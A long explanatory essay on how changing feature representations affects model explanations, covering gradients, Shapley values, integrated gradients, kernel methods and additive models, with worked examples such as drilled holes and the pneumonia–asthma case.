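The explanation in the last row changes only one feature. The points within a given total movement of the hole form a diamond. Because the ellipse has no dents, the diamond stays inside it as long as all four corners do. As the diamond grows, it therefore first touches the ellipse at a corner, where only one feature has changed.

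Which change is smallest therefore depends on how distance is measured. If the operator adjusts the drill with two separate screws, it may make sense to add the two movements. If a 1 mm error matters more in one direction than the other, it may be better to measure each movement as a fraction of the limit in that direction. It's hard to think of a practical reason to measure distance in the squared coordinates.

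We can calculate the gradient in the squares and still measure distance in millimetres. Near this hole, one unit of $z_1$ corresponds to about a quarter of a millimetre and one unit of $z_2$ to about half a millimetre. Dividing the gradient in the squares by these lengths gives (−0.444, −0.5), the gradient per millimetre. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) builds this conversion into a measure of influence, which combines the gradient with a matrix that specifies how to measure small perturbations and that somebody has to choose. The paper proves that this measure stays the same under any smooth invertible change of coordinates, unlike the size of the gradient alone.

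### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Both methods divide the difference in score between an input $x$ and a reference $x'$ among the features. The natural reference here is a hole on the mark, (0, 0).

For Shapley values, let $v(S)$ be the score of an input whose features in the set $S$ have their actual values and whose other features have their reference values. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the share of feature $i$ is

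$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. If we move the hole right and then up, its score goes from 1 to 0.556 to 0.306. If we move it up and then right, the score goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.306. In either order, the horizontal error lowers the score by 0.444 and the vertical error lowers it by 0.25, so the Shapley values are −0.444 and −0.25.

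Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, partly because a gradient can miss a change altogether. In their example, the score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the score is higher than at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, and multiply by the distance in each feature:

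$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

For the hole, the line passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The horizontal rate is $-4\alpha/9$, which averages −2/9, and multiplying by 2 gives a horizontal share of −0.444. The vertical rate is $-\alpha/2$, which averages −1/4, so the vertical share is −0.25.

With the squared features, both methods return the contributions, −0.444 and −0.25. The results agree because the score is a constant plus one term for each feature. Each term falls by the same amount whatever order the features change in and whatever route they take, and squaring a feature doesn't change that amount.

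When features interact, the two methods can disagree even in the same coordinates. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output difference of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values give ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make the same comparison with the input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. This appears to be a slip, since their definition again gives ½ to each feature.

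### A line that is straight in only one set of coordinates

Integrated gradients can also give different attributions after a change of coordinates. Suppose the score is $x_1^2x_2^2$, or $z_1z_2$ in the squared coordinates $z_i = x_i^2$. In the original coordinates, the score rises from 0 at the reference (1, 0) to 4 at the hole at (2, 1).

In the squares, the straight line runs from (1, 0) to (4, 1). Along it, $z_2$ averages 0.5 and $z_1$ averages 2.5, so the shares are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the horizontal error and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 for the vertical one. In millimetres, the line passes through $(1+\alpha, \alpha)$, and the shares are

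$$\int_0^1 2(1+\alpha)\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1.17, \qquad \int_0^1 2(1+\alpha)^2\alpha\,d\alpha = 2.83.$$

The straight line in millimetres and the straight line in the squares follow different routes. Halfway along the first, the hole is at (1.5, 0.5), whose squares are (2.25, 0.25), while the midpoint of the second is (2.5, 0.5). The Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5 in both sets of coordinates.

The two explanations differ only because the features interact and the reference is non-zero. If the reference is (0, 0), the straight path $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ becomes $(4\alpha^2, \alpha^2)$ in the squared features. This path is also straight, so the shares are 2 and 2 in both sets of coordinates.

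Sundararajan and colleagues show that averaging along any path from reference to input gives shares with the right total. They defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But their defence isn't a reason to prefer millimetres over their squares, or the reverse, because a path that is straight in the squares also gives equal shares to interchangeable features with equal values.

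Sundararajan and Najmi use a different list of conditions. Affine scale invariance requires a feature's share to stay the same when its unit or zero point changes, so a temperature gets the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Proportionality requires shares to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these two conditions and three standard ones. The conditions rule out a route that is straight in the squares, because moving the zero point would change the route. They don't require the shares to stay the same when the features are squared.

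Even shifting the zero point of the inputs can change an explanation unless the reference shifts too. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same images with values shifted to between −1 and 0, adjusting only its internal constants so that every prediction stayed the same. Both networks had the same gradients, but gradient times input gave different pictures. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference also changed, because zero means black in one version and white in the other. Using each version's darkest pixel value as the reference avoided the problem.

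That remedy failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, because a uniformly dark reference doesn't include the pattern. The pattern then appeared in the explanation, although the network's constants cancelled it exactly.

### When Shapley values survive a change of features

Shapley values do better than integrated gradients here because every input in their calculation combines actual and reference values, with no values in between. If each new feature depends on only one old feature, combining the values and then transforming them gives the same input as transforming them first. Each $v(S)$ therefore stays the same, and so do the shares. The equivalence for rounded ages in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* follows from the same argument.

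For a fixed reference, the map doesn't have to be invertible, as long as the new features determine the score. Squaring meets this condition, even though it loses the signs.

Other versions of the Shapley value define $v(S)$ as the average score of all inputs that share the known features. These versions need an invertible map. Suppose half of all holes are at (−2, 0), a quarter are at (2, 1), and a quarter are at (2, −1). The average score is 0.431, and the hole at (2, 1) scores 0.125 below it. In the original features, either $x_1 = 2$ or $x_2 = 1$ is enough to determine that hole's score, so each gets a share of −0.0625. The sign of $x_1$ is informative here, even though the classifier ignores it, because only holes with positive $x_1$ have $x_2 = \pm 1$. Squaring removes the sign, so every hole has $z_1 = 4$, and $z_1$ gets nothing while $z_2$ gets the full −0.125.

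Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, prove the general result for a related quantity, the share of the score's variance across inputs that each feature explains. Replacing each feature separately with an invertible function of itself leaves these shares unchanged, because knowing the new value tells you the old one, and vice versa. They also consider the score $10^6x_1 + x_2$ when $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$. The gradient is a million times larger for $x_1$ than for $x_2$, but the two features get equal shares because each determines the other.

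In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) state the result for single predictions when the change of coordinates is smooth and invertible. It applies to an existing model rewritten in the new features, but not to a new model trained on them.

The result doesn't cover merging values, which distorts explanations by varying amounts. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested six ways of grouping ages for a fixed income classifier. Depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of people received a markedly different SHAP attribution with no change in their predicted class. But the ranking of features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979. Hwang and colleagues, using other data and models, found that when age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places in the ranking. Putting White people in the same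 category as either Asian or Black people could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

Splitting a feature isn't covered either. Many models replace a categorical feature with yes/no features, one for each value, and people often add up their Shapley values to get the original feature's share. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally wrong, because the number of features affects the averaging. In one of their simulated examples, even the sum's sign depended on the encoding. Treating the yes/no features as a single unit gives the correct value. Hwang and colleagues used the sum for race, so their figures may not equal the Shapley value of race as one feature.

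Mixing features changes each feature's share of a score difference, even when the score is linear and the map is invertible. Under the courier's original score, $x_1 + 2x_2$, length accounted for 10 of the difference between the 50 by 30 and 40 by 20 parcels, and width for 20. If we instead describe each parcel by half its perimeter, $s = x_1 + x_2$, and its width, the score becomes $s + x_2$, so the half-perimeter accounts for 20 and width for only 10. Width's share has halved although the widths and the classifier are the same. An extra centimetre of width adds 2 to the score if the length stays fixed, but only 1 if the half-perimeter stays fixed, because the length then has to shrink by a centimetre. Explaining an image in terms of frequencies also mixes features, since each frequency depends on all the pixels.

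Mixing features can also make an explanation sparser, meaning that fewer features get a non-zero share. A 50 by 10 parcel scores 10 less than a 40 by 20 one: length contributes +10 and width contributes −20. In the new features, width accounts for the whole difference because both parcels have the same half-perimeter.

The choice of features also matters for interactions. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider the score $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with reference values of zero. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, although setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the score by 2 and setting $x_1$ to zero by only 1. Their method groups features that interact and gives each group a single value, so $x_1$ gets 1 and the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ gets 2. This avoids splitting the pair's value arbitrarily, but the explanation doesn't distinguish between $x_2$ and $x_3$.

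### What an attribution has to specify

The choice of score also affects the attributions. The classifier makes the same decisions with the score $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius from the scaled polar coordinates. With this score, the Shapley values at (2, 1) are −0.5 and −0.333 instead of −0.444 and −0.25. If we explain the yes/no decision itself, both values are zero, because the classifier accepts all four combinations of actual and reference values.

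In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) find larger disagreements when they compare three outputs of the same simple model: the log-odds (the weighted sum before its conversion to a probability), the probability, and the decision to accept or reject. A feature's Shapley value can change sign from one output to another, and the most important feature can change too.

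Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Four items would settle most of the disagreements in this example: which score the attribution explains, what counts as a feature, what the reference is, and which path or set of combinations the method uses. Three more cover how the method treats absent features, which mathematical conditions it satisfies, and how much its results vary between runs. The remaining three are a check that the attribution depends on the trained model or its data, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. The checklist doesn't cover nearest-point explanations, for which authors would also need to state how they measure distance.

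The table below assumes that the new features reproduce the score exactly, so that $f(x) = g(z)$ for every input.

| Property | Effect of the change of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Preserved | The classifier accepts the hole at (2, 1) in both descriptions |
| Score | Preserved | 0.306 in both |
| Distances and nearest point | May change | (2.25, 1.33) in millimetres, (2.11, 1.42) in the squares |
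| Gradient | May change | (−0.444, −0.5) and (−0.111, −0.25) |
| Gradient times input | May change | Twice as large in millimetres as in the squares |
| Shapley values, fixed reference | Preserved if each feature changes separately; may change if features mix | The share of width falls from 20 to 10 |
| Integrated gradients | Preserved if each feature changes separately and the score has no interactions; otherwise may change | 1.17 and 2.83 in millimetres, 1.5 and 2.5 in the squares |
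| Ranking of features | May change | The gradient at (2.5, 1) ranks the horizontal error first in millimetres and second in the squares |
| Sparsity | May change | Length and width both get shares, or width alone does |

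## Kernel and additive models: letting the learning algorithm choose the transformation

In the ellipse examples, someone who already knew the shape of the boundary picked the new features. Usually nobody knows the shape in advance, so the transformation has to be learned. Kernel methods start from a very long list of ready-made features, such as all products up to some degree, and training sets the weight of each one. Additive models fix only the form of the score, a sum of one curve per feature, and training fits the curves. Either way, the boundary is linear in the new features but may still be hard to interpret.

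### The kernel trick

To take the dot product of two lists of numbers, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For two holes $x$ and $y$ in the metal plate, it is $x \cdot y = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$. Squaring it gives

$$(x \cdot y)^2 = x_1^2y_1^2 + 2x_1x_2y_1y_2 + x_2^2y_2^2 = \varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(y), \qquad \varphi(x) = \bigl(x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2\bigr).$$

For the holes at (2, 1) and (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and its square is 9. Computing the new features, (4, 2.83, 1) and (1, 1.41, 1), and then taking their dot product also gives 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, but takes more steps.

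A function that equals a dot product in some feature space is a kernel. Some learning algorithms use their inputs only through dot products, and the kernel trick is to put a kernel in place of each one. The algorithm then fits a linear boundary in the new features without ever writing them out. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a classifier that assigns an input to the class whose average, in the new feature space, is nearer. Its score is

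$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in -} k(x, x_i) + b,$$

where the sums run over the $n_+$ training examples of one class and the $n_-$ of the other, and $b$ also depends only on kernel values. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine, instead puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Its score still has the same general form, $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x)$ plus a constant, with one weight $\alpha_i$ per training example. The representer theorem guarantees this form for a large family of training procedures, even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

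Two training holes are enough to write the tilted ellipse this way. Give the hole at (1, 1) a weight of 1 and the hole at (1, −1) a weight of 4, and the score is

$$1 \cdot (x_1 + x_2)^2 + 4 \cdot (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 5x_1^2 - 6x_1x_2 + 5x_2^2.$$

These weights come from solving two equations by hand. Training would usually spread the weight over more holes. The engineer can't tell from what's on the left how much $x_1^2$ or the product counts. To find out, we have to multiply each training hole's features by its weight and add the results, which is easy with three features: $(1, \sqrt{2}, 1) + 4\,(1, -\sqrt{2}, 1) = (5, -3\sqrt{2}, 5)$.

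Adding 1 before squaring, as in $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$, also includes $x_1$, $x_2$ and a constant as features, so the decision boundary can be any ellipse, shifted or tilted.

### Why more dimensions make separation likelier

Suppose we have $p$ points and label each one with one of two classes, which we can do in $2^p$ ways. Cover's theorem counts how many of these labellings a linear boundary can separate. If the score has $N$ weights, including the constant, the number is

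$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i},$$

provided that the points have no special alignment in the new feature space.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. Take any separable labelling of the first $p$ points. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the labellings that extend in two ways number $C(p, N-1)$, and

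$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1).$$

Thomas Cover's report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) applies the count to curved boundaries. Cover passes each input through a list of "measurement functions", which turn a curved surface in the original space into a hyperplane in the new one. He also studies how well the training points determine the class of a new point. He calls a new point ambiguous if some separating boundaries put it in one class and some in the other, that is, if the labelling extends to it in two ways. Here are both results for ten points in the plane.

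| Boundary | Weights | Separable labellings, out of 1,024 | Chance that an eleventh point is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 92 (9%) | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 6 | 764 (75%) | 67% |
| Cubic curve | 10 | 1,024 (100%) | 99.8% |

The last column assumes that all separable labellings are equally likely. Cover's calculation leaves out two effects, that real classes aren't random and that training algorithms tend to put the boundary midway between the classes. But the table does show the drawback of easy separation. Because the cubic curves can fit any labelling of the ten points, a successful fit is almost no help in predicting the label of the eleventh.

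Exactly half of all labellings are separable when there are two points per weight ($p = 2N$). A general quadratic boundary in a hundred features has 5,151 weights, including the constant, so this happens at 10,302 points.

### A linear boundary that nobody can read

With $d$ original features and all products up to degree $m$, the number of terms, constant included, is

$$D = \binom{d+m}{m}.$$

That is 10 terms for three features at degree 2, and 176,851 for a hundred features at degree 3. (The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) counts $1 + d + \dots + d^m$ instead, which gives 1,010,101 in the second case, because it lists $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ separately.) Comparing two inputs of a hundred features with the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^3$ takes only about a hundred multiplications, however many terms there are.

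The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. Its list of features never ends. For a single original feature and $\sigma = 1$, it is

$$\varphi(x) = e^{-x^2/2}\left(1,\ x,\ \frac{x^2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{x^3}{\sqrt{6}},\ \dots\right).$$

The boundary is a hyperplane in this space, so it is linear in the same sense that made the courier's rule easy to explain. But we can't print infinitely many weights, and a list of 176,851 wouldn't help a reader either.

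The sum over training examples is finite, so one could also explain a decision by pointing to past cases that the input resembles. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that doctors and lawyers often check decisions this way. This is reasonable when a few examples account for most of the sum. Hofmann and colleagues note that many of the $\alpha_i$ are often zero, but that the number of remaining terms can still be too large in practice.

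### Diagnosing tissue from three colours

With few original features and a low degree, the list is short enough to write out. Sitnik and Kopriva (2022), in *Clustering and Classification of Low-Dimensional Data in Explicit Feature Map Domain*, did this for a classifier of liver tissue removed from patients with colon cancer. The classifier is meant to help give a diagnosis during surgery. Each input is a single pixel from an image of stained tissue, and its features are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1. Seven people, four of them pathologists, labelled the pixels as cancerous or not, and the majority label was used.

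The training set contains about 83 million pixels, too many to train a standard kernel classifier on all at once. An explicit feature map avoids the problem. For the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$, the ten features are

$$1,\ \sqrt{2}R,\ \sqrt{2}G,\ \sqrt{2}B,\ \sqrt{2}RG,\ \sqrt{2}RB,\ \sqrt{2}GB,\ R^2,\ G^2,\ B^2.$$

Sitnik and Kopriva print the three linear terms as $R/\sqrt{2}$ and so on, which doesn't match their kernel, but this hardly matters because training can adjust the weights to compensate. For the Gaussian kernel, they cut off the infinite list of features at degree 2, which again leaves ten features and only approximates the kernel.

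They trained a logistic classifier on these features, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability of cancer. They tested it on 24 images from six patients who were not in the training set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

| Classifier | Cancerous pixels it recognised | Other pixels it recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 94.1% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
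| Polynomial features, degree 3 | 86.2% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| Gaussian features, degree 2 | 80.3% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Majority vote of 58 three-colour classifiers | 72.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepLabV3+, a deep network | 88.2% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The Gaussian features add 12 points to the single classifier. I'd be careful about crediting all of that to the curved boundary, though. The 58 voters each learned from one image, used nothing but the original colours, and came within about a point of the best result. The single three-colour classifier called nearly two thirds of the non-cancerous pixels cancerous, so it may simply have had a badly placed threshold. (The vote is itself no longer a linear classifier, and 58 sets of weights are harder to read than one.)

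Sitnik and Kopriva argue that the richer classifier stays interpretable because every new feature is a known formula in features that people already understand. To support this, they computed Shapley values for a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, first with the three colours and then with the ten polynomial features. With the three colours, all three raised the prediction on average. With the polynomial features, the products $RG$ and $GB$ were also important. They attribute this to the stain, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink, both of which are mixtures. In the Shapley maps, they also noticed spots where the experts' labels may be wrong.

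The formulas are readable, but the attributions are less reliable. One of the ten features is the constant 1. Knowing its value makes no difference to any prediction, so its Shapley value has to be zero. Sitnik and Kopriva report a map in which the constant has sizeable values everywhere, with one sign in the cancerous region and the opposite sign outside it, and they interpret this as a trade-off between the two kinds of error. These nonzero values can only be an artefact of the calculation, which also produced the maps for the other features.

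They leave out the maps for $R^2$, $G^2$ and $B^2$ because these look the same as the maps for $R$, $G$ and $B$. The maps had to match because their version of the Shapley value averages over inputs that share the known features, and since a colour value is never negative, knowing $R^2$ is the same as knowing $R$. An exact calculation would give $R$ and $R^2$ equal shares even if the classifier put all its weight on one of them.

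They also add up the shares and take the larger total with the new features, 0.371 instead of 0.345, as confirmation that the new features helped. But the shares always add up to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, so a larger total means that the predictions lie further from the average, which can happen even when they are wrong.

The biggest gap in the argument is that the explained classifier isn't the one that did best. On this patch the ten polynomial features raised balanced accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.9%. The 77.2% in the table is for the Gaussian features, which Sitnik and Kopriva say have the same structure with different coefficients. But in their derivation, the "coefficient" includes the factor $e^{-2(R^2+G^2+B^2)}$ when $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the "red" feature depends on all three colours. Raising a pixel's green value from 0.2 to 0.6 nearly halves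 its red feature, even if its red and blue values stay the same. Raising red increases the feature only until red reaches 0.5, then decreases it. The constant feature also varies, and is larger for darker pixels.

The weights on the polynomial features have the problem we met with the shifted ellipse. Any change in red changes both $R$ and $R^2$, so neither weight alone describes the effect of a possible change. We can solve this by drawing the weighted sum of $R$ and $R^2$ as a single curve, and doing the same for the other two colours. The classifier then consists of three curves, one for each colour, and three products.

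### One curve per feature

An additive model has this form from the start. Its score is

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

and training chooses the curves $f_1, \dots, f_d$ as well as the constant. For a yes/no outcome the score is usually the log-odds, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. If we take $z_j = f_j(x_j)$ as the new features, every weight is 1 and the boundary is linear. The curvature now sits in $d$ graphs that a reader can look at one by one.

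Attributions are simple too. With a fixed reference, each feature's Shapley value is just the difference in height between two points on its curve.

One way to learn a curve is to use a spline, which is made of short pieces that meet at points called knots, as in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). In the simplest kind, training sets the curve's height at each knot, and straight lines connect neighbouring knots. With knots at every whole millimetre, such a curve could match the horizontal part of the ellipse's score, $x_1^2/9$, exactly at 2 and 3 mm, but at 2.5 mm it would give 0.72 instead of 0.69. Closer knots reduce this error but make it easier for the curve to fit noise in the data, so people often add a penalty for sudden changes of slope.

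An additive model can recover the centred ellipse with the curves $x_1^2/9$ and $x_2^2/4$. It can recover the shifted ellipse as easily, with $(x_1 - 2)^2/9$ as the first curve. Nobody has to know the centre beforehand, because it is the lowest point of the learned curve. The misleading weight of −4/9 on $x_1$ doesn't appear. An additive model could also learn the courier's area rule, with a logarithm for each side.

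It can't learn the tilted ellipse, $5x_1^2 - 6x_1x_2 + 5x_2^2 = 8$. The classifier accepts the holes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which give 4, and rejects those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which give 16. In any additive model,

$$f(1, 1) + f(-1, -1) = f(1, -1) + f(-1, 1),$$

because both sides contain the same four curve heights, plus the constant twice. If the model accepts the first two holes, the left side is at most twice the threshold. If it rejects the other two, the right side is more than twice the threshold. So no choice of curves classifies even these four holes correctly.

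Adding one term, $f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = -6x_1x_2$, solves this. Additive models with such pair terms are called GA²Ms, and a reader can inspect each pair term as a heat map. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would also work, since the ellipse is additive in $u$ and $v$, but an additive model can't find the rotation itself because each of its curves depends on only one feature.

### Pneumonia and asthma

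The best-known use of these models goes back to a mid-1990s project on patients with pneumonia. Hospitals wanted to admit those at high risk of dying and treat the others at home, and neural networks predicted the risk best. But another method in the same project learned a readable rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have been dangerous. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know of. They therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

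In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the data sets for *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The data set covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each with 46 features, including age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The table below reports AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

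| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 |

The differences are small, and the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. The additive models were about as accurate as the alternatives at the time. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model with pair terms and the boosted trees both scored about 0.783, compared with 0.752 for logistic regression.

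The full pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 pair terms. Caruana and colleagues first fitted the curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well each explained the remaining errors, and used held-out data to decide how many to keep.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. This time, anyone who looked through the graphs could see it and repair the model by deleting or redrawing the term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect this was also because those patients received earlier and more aggressive care. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and says the 1990s networks had probably learned the chest-pain and heart-disease patterns too. Nobody noticed these patterns at the time because the rule-learning method had produced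 no rules about them.

The heart-rate curve is high at very low and very high rates and flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. This shape looks medically plausible, but no patient's outcome supports the flat part, because the data contain no recorded rates in that range. Whoever compiled the data apparently entered every normal rate as 0, together with the missing ones, and 91% of patients have a 0. The flat part does correctly describe what the model would compute for a rate of 80.

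The graphs are a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier because they are the classifier. But a doctor can't use them to tell what would happen to a patient under different care. *FlagGAM (2026)*, which describes an additive model built from simple threshold rules, similarly warns that the rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or sampling patterns, and that users shouldn't treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds without checking them against expert knowledge.

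### When features move together

Another problem is that several sets of curves can fit the same data when features are correlated. Suppose the factory's drill has a fault, and in every hole of the training set the vertical error is exactly half the horizontal one. Then $x_1^2/9 + x_2^2/4$ equals both $25x_1^2/144$ and $25x_2^2/36$ for every hole, so all three expressions fit the training data equally well.

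| Curve for $x_1$ | Curve for $x_2$ | Score at (2, 1) | Score at (3, 0) | Score at (0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2/9$ | $x_2^2/4$ | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| $25x_1^2/144$ | none | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0 |
| none | $25x_2^2/36$ | 0.69 | 0 | 4.34 |

The engineer would conclude from the second version that vertical errors don't matter, and from the third that horizontal errors don't. Once somebody repairs the drill and holes appear at (3, 0) or (0, 2.5), the three classifiers also make different decisions.

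Statisticians call this problem concurvity. An ordinary correlation coefficient can miss it. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1^2$, and each value of $x_1$ is as common as its negative, the coefficient is zero, but any amount of $x_1^2$ can still shift from one curve to the other without changing the model's predictions. In real data the relation is rarely exact, so one split usually fits slightly better than the rest, but which one may depend on a few examples.

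Caruana and colleagues refitted their model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied. Readers can see from these when a curve is unstable, but not which other curve compensates for its changes, since each graph has its own error bars.

Concurvity also makes a model harder to repair. Deleting the asthma term removes only the part of the pattern that ended up in that term. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are features too, and if they often occur together with asthma, their curves may contain some of the same effect. Retraining without the asthma feature would probably shift more of that effect into their curves.

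### Where additive models stand

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their spline model on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular data sets. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods for both regression and classification. They also cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 data sets, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five black-box methods.

They then made the test harder for 40 of the data sets. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each one, trained the models on the remaining data and tested them inside the hole, using a search procedure to find the regions where models failed worst. Their model lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a leading method based on boosted trees (p = 0.006). A smooth curve can bridge a gap plausibly, whereas trees predict in steps.

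The model behind these results has a term for every pair of features, because single curves alone did worse. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, it would need 1,035 heat maps instead of 10. Dimitriadis and colleagues also set the smoothness penalty to zero, so the curves can be jagged. The ranking therefore shows that the additive form loses little accuracy on tabular data, but not that a person could read the models that achieved that accuracy.

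Even with pair terms, an additive model cannot represent every interaction among three or more features. Suppose a machine has three switches and should run only when an even number of them are on. To classify all eight settings correctly, a model must give the four that should run a higher total score than the other four. But each curve and pair term adds the same amount to both totals, so a model with only these terms must get at least one setting wrong. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on data where interactions among many features dominate, but they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

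Training has also become faster. GAMformer, a neural network from 2024, takes in a data set and outputs the curves in a single pass, with no separate fitting.

The heat maps can be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pair terms in popular additive models, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, have such irregular contours and sharp local jumps that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. The paper instead restricts each pair term to a single smooth bump, which may be lopsided. On six data sets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted pair terms, though getting closer required more bumps for the reader to inspect.

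## Do people understand transformed features better? House prices, growth curves and fuel use

Koike's complaint about jagged heat maps is a claim about readers, and so is Nõmm's guess that doctors would more easily follow an explanation in terms of tremor. Such claims have to be tested on people. Some researchers have asked people how useful they find explanations in familiar features, and most groups found them useful. Others have counted correct answers when a new unit or axis turns a curve into a straight line. The straight lines helped with some questions and badly misled people on others.

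### Four descriptions of one block of houses

Suppose an estate agent wants to know why a model predicts a certain median price for a block of houses in California. Standard explanation software shows her one bar per feature, including a latitude of 37.73, a longitude of −122.41, ocean_prox_nearbay with the value 1.00, and a median income of 1.23. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a software system that converts such explanations into features people know. The converted explanation shows that the block is in San Bruno, near the bay, and has a median income of $34,231.

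Pyreal distinguishes four feature spaces, which can all describe the same block.

| Feature space | Who or what needs it | Location of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nobody in particular; the data arrive this way | latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | The model | neighborhood_is_oceanview = True |
| Algorithm-ready | The explanation method | neighborhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | The reader | Oceanview (San Francisco) |

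The model-ready version is one-hot encoded: each neighbourhood has its own yes/no column, and exactly one column is true for each block. The algorithm-ready version exists because some explanation methods shuffle a feature's values between blocks and measure how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling a single yes/no column could put a block in two neighbourhoods or in none, so the method shuffles the whole category. Some of the four spaces are often the same. For an engineer debugging the model, for example, the interpretable space may be the model's own.

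Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of an interpretable feature space in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, after working on five applied projects. In one, social workers used a model's risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Most of their confusion came from the features, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", even though people had chosen every feature by hand and named it in English.

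The 2022 paper distinguishes readable features from understandable ones. Its example is the logarithm of humidity, a name anyone can understand for a quantity few people can reason about. It also recommends squaring a feature that a model uses as a square root, so readers see the original value. Both points are a problem for anyone who wants to straighten a decision boundary, because the maps that do so consist mostly of logarithms, squares and products.

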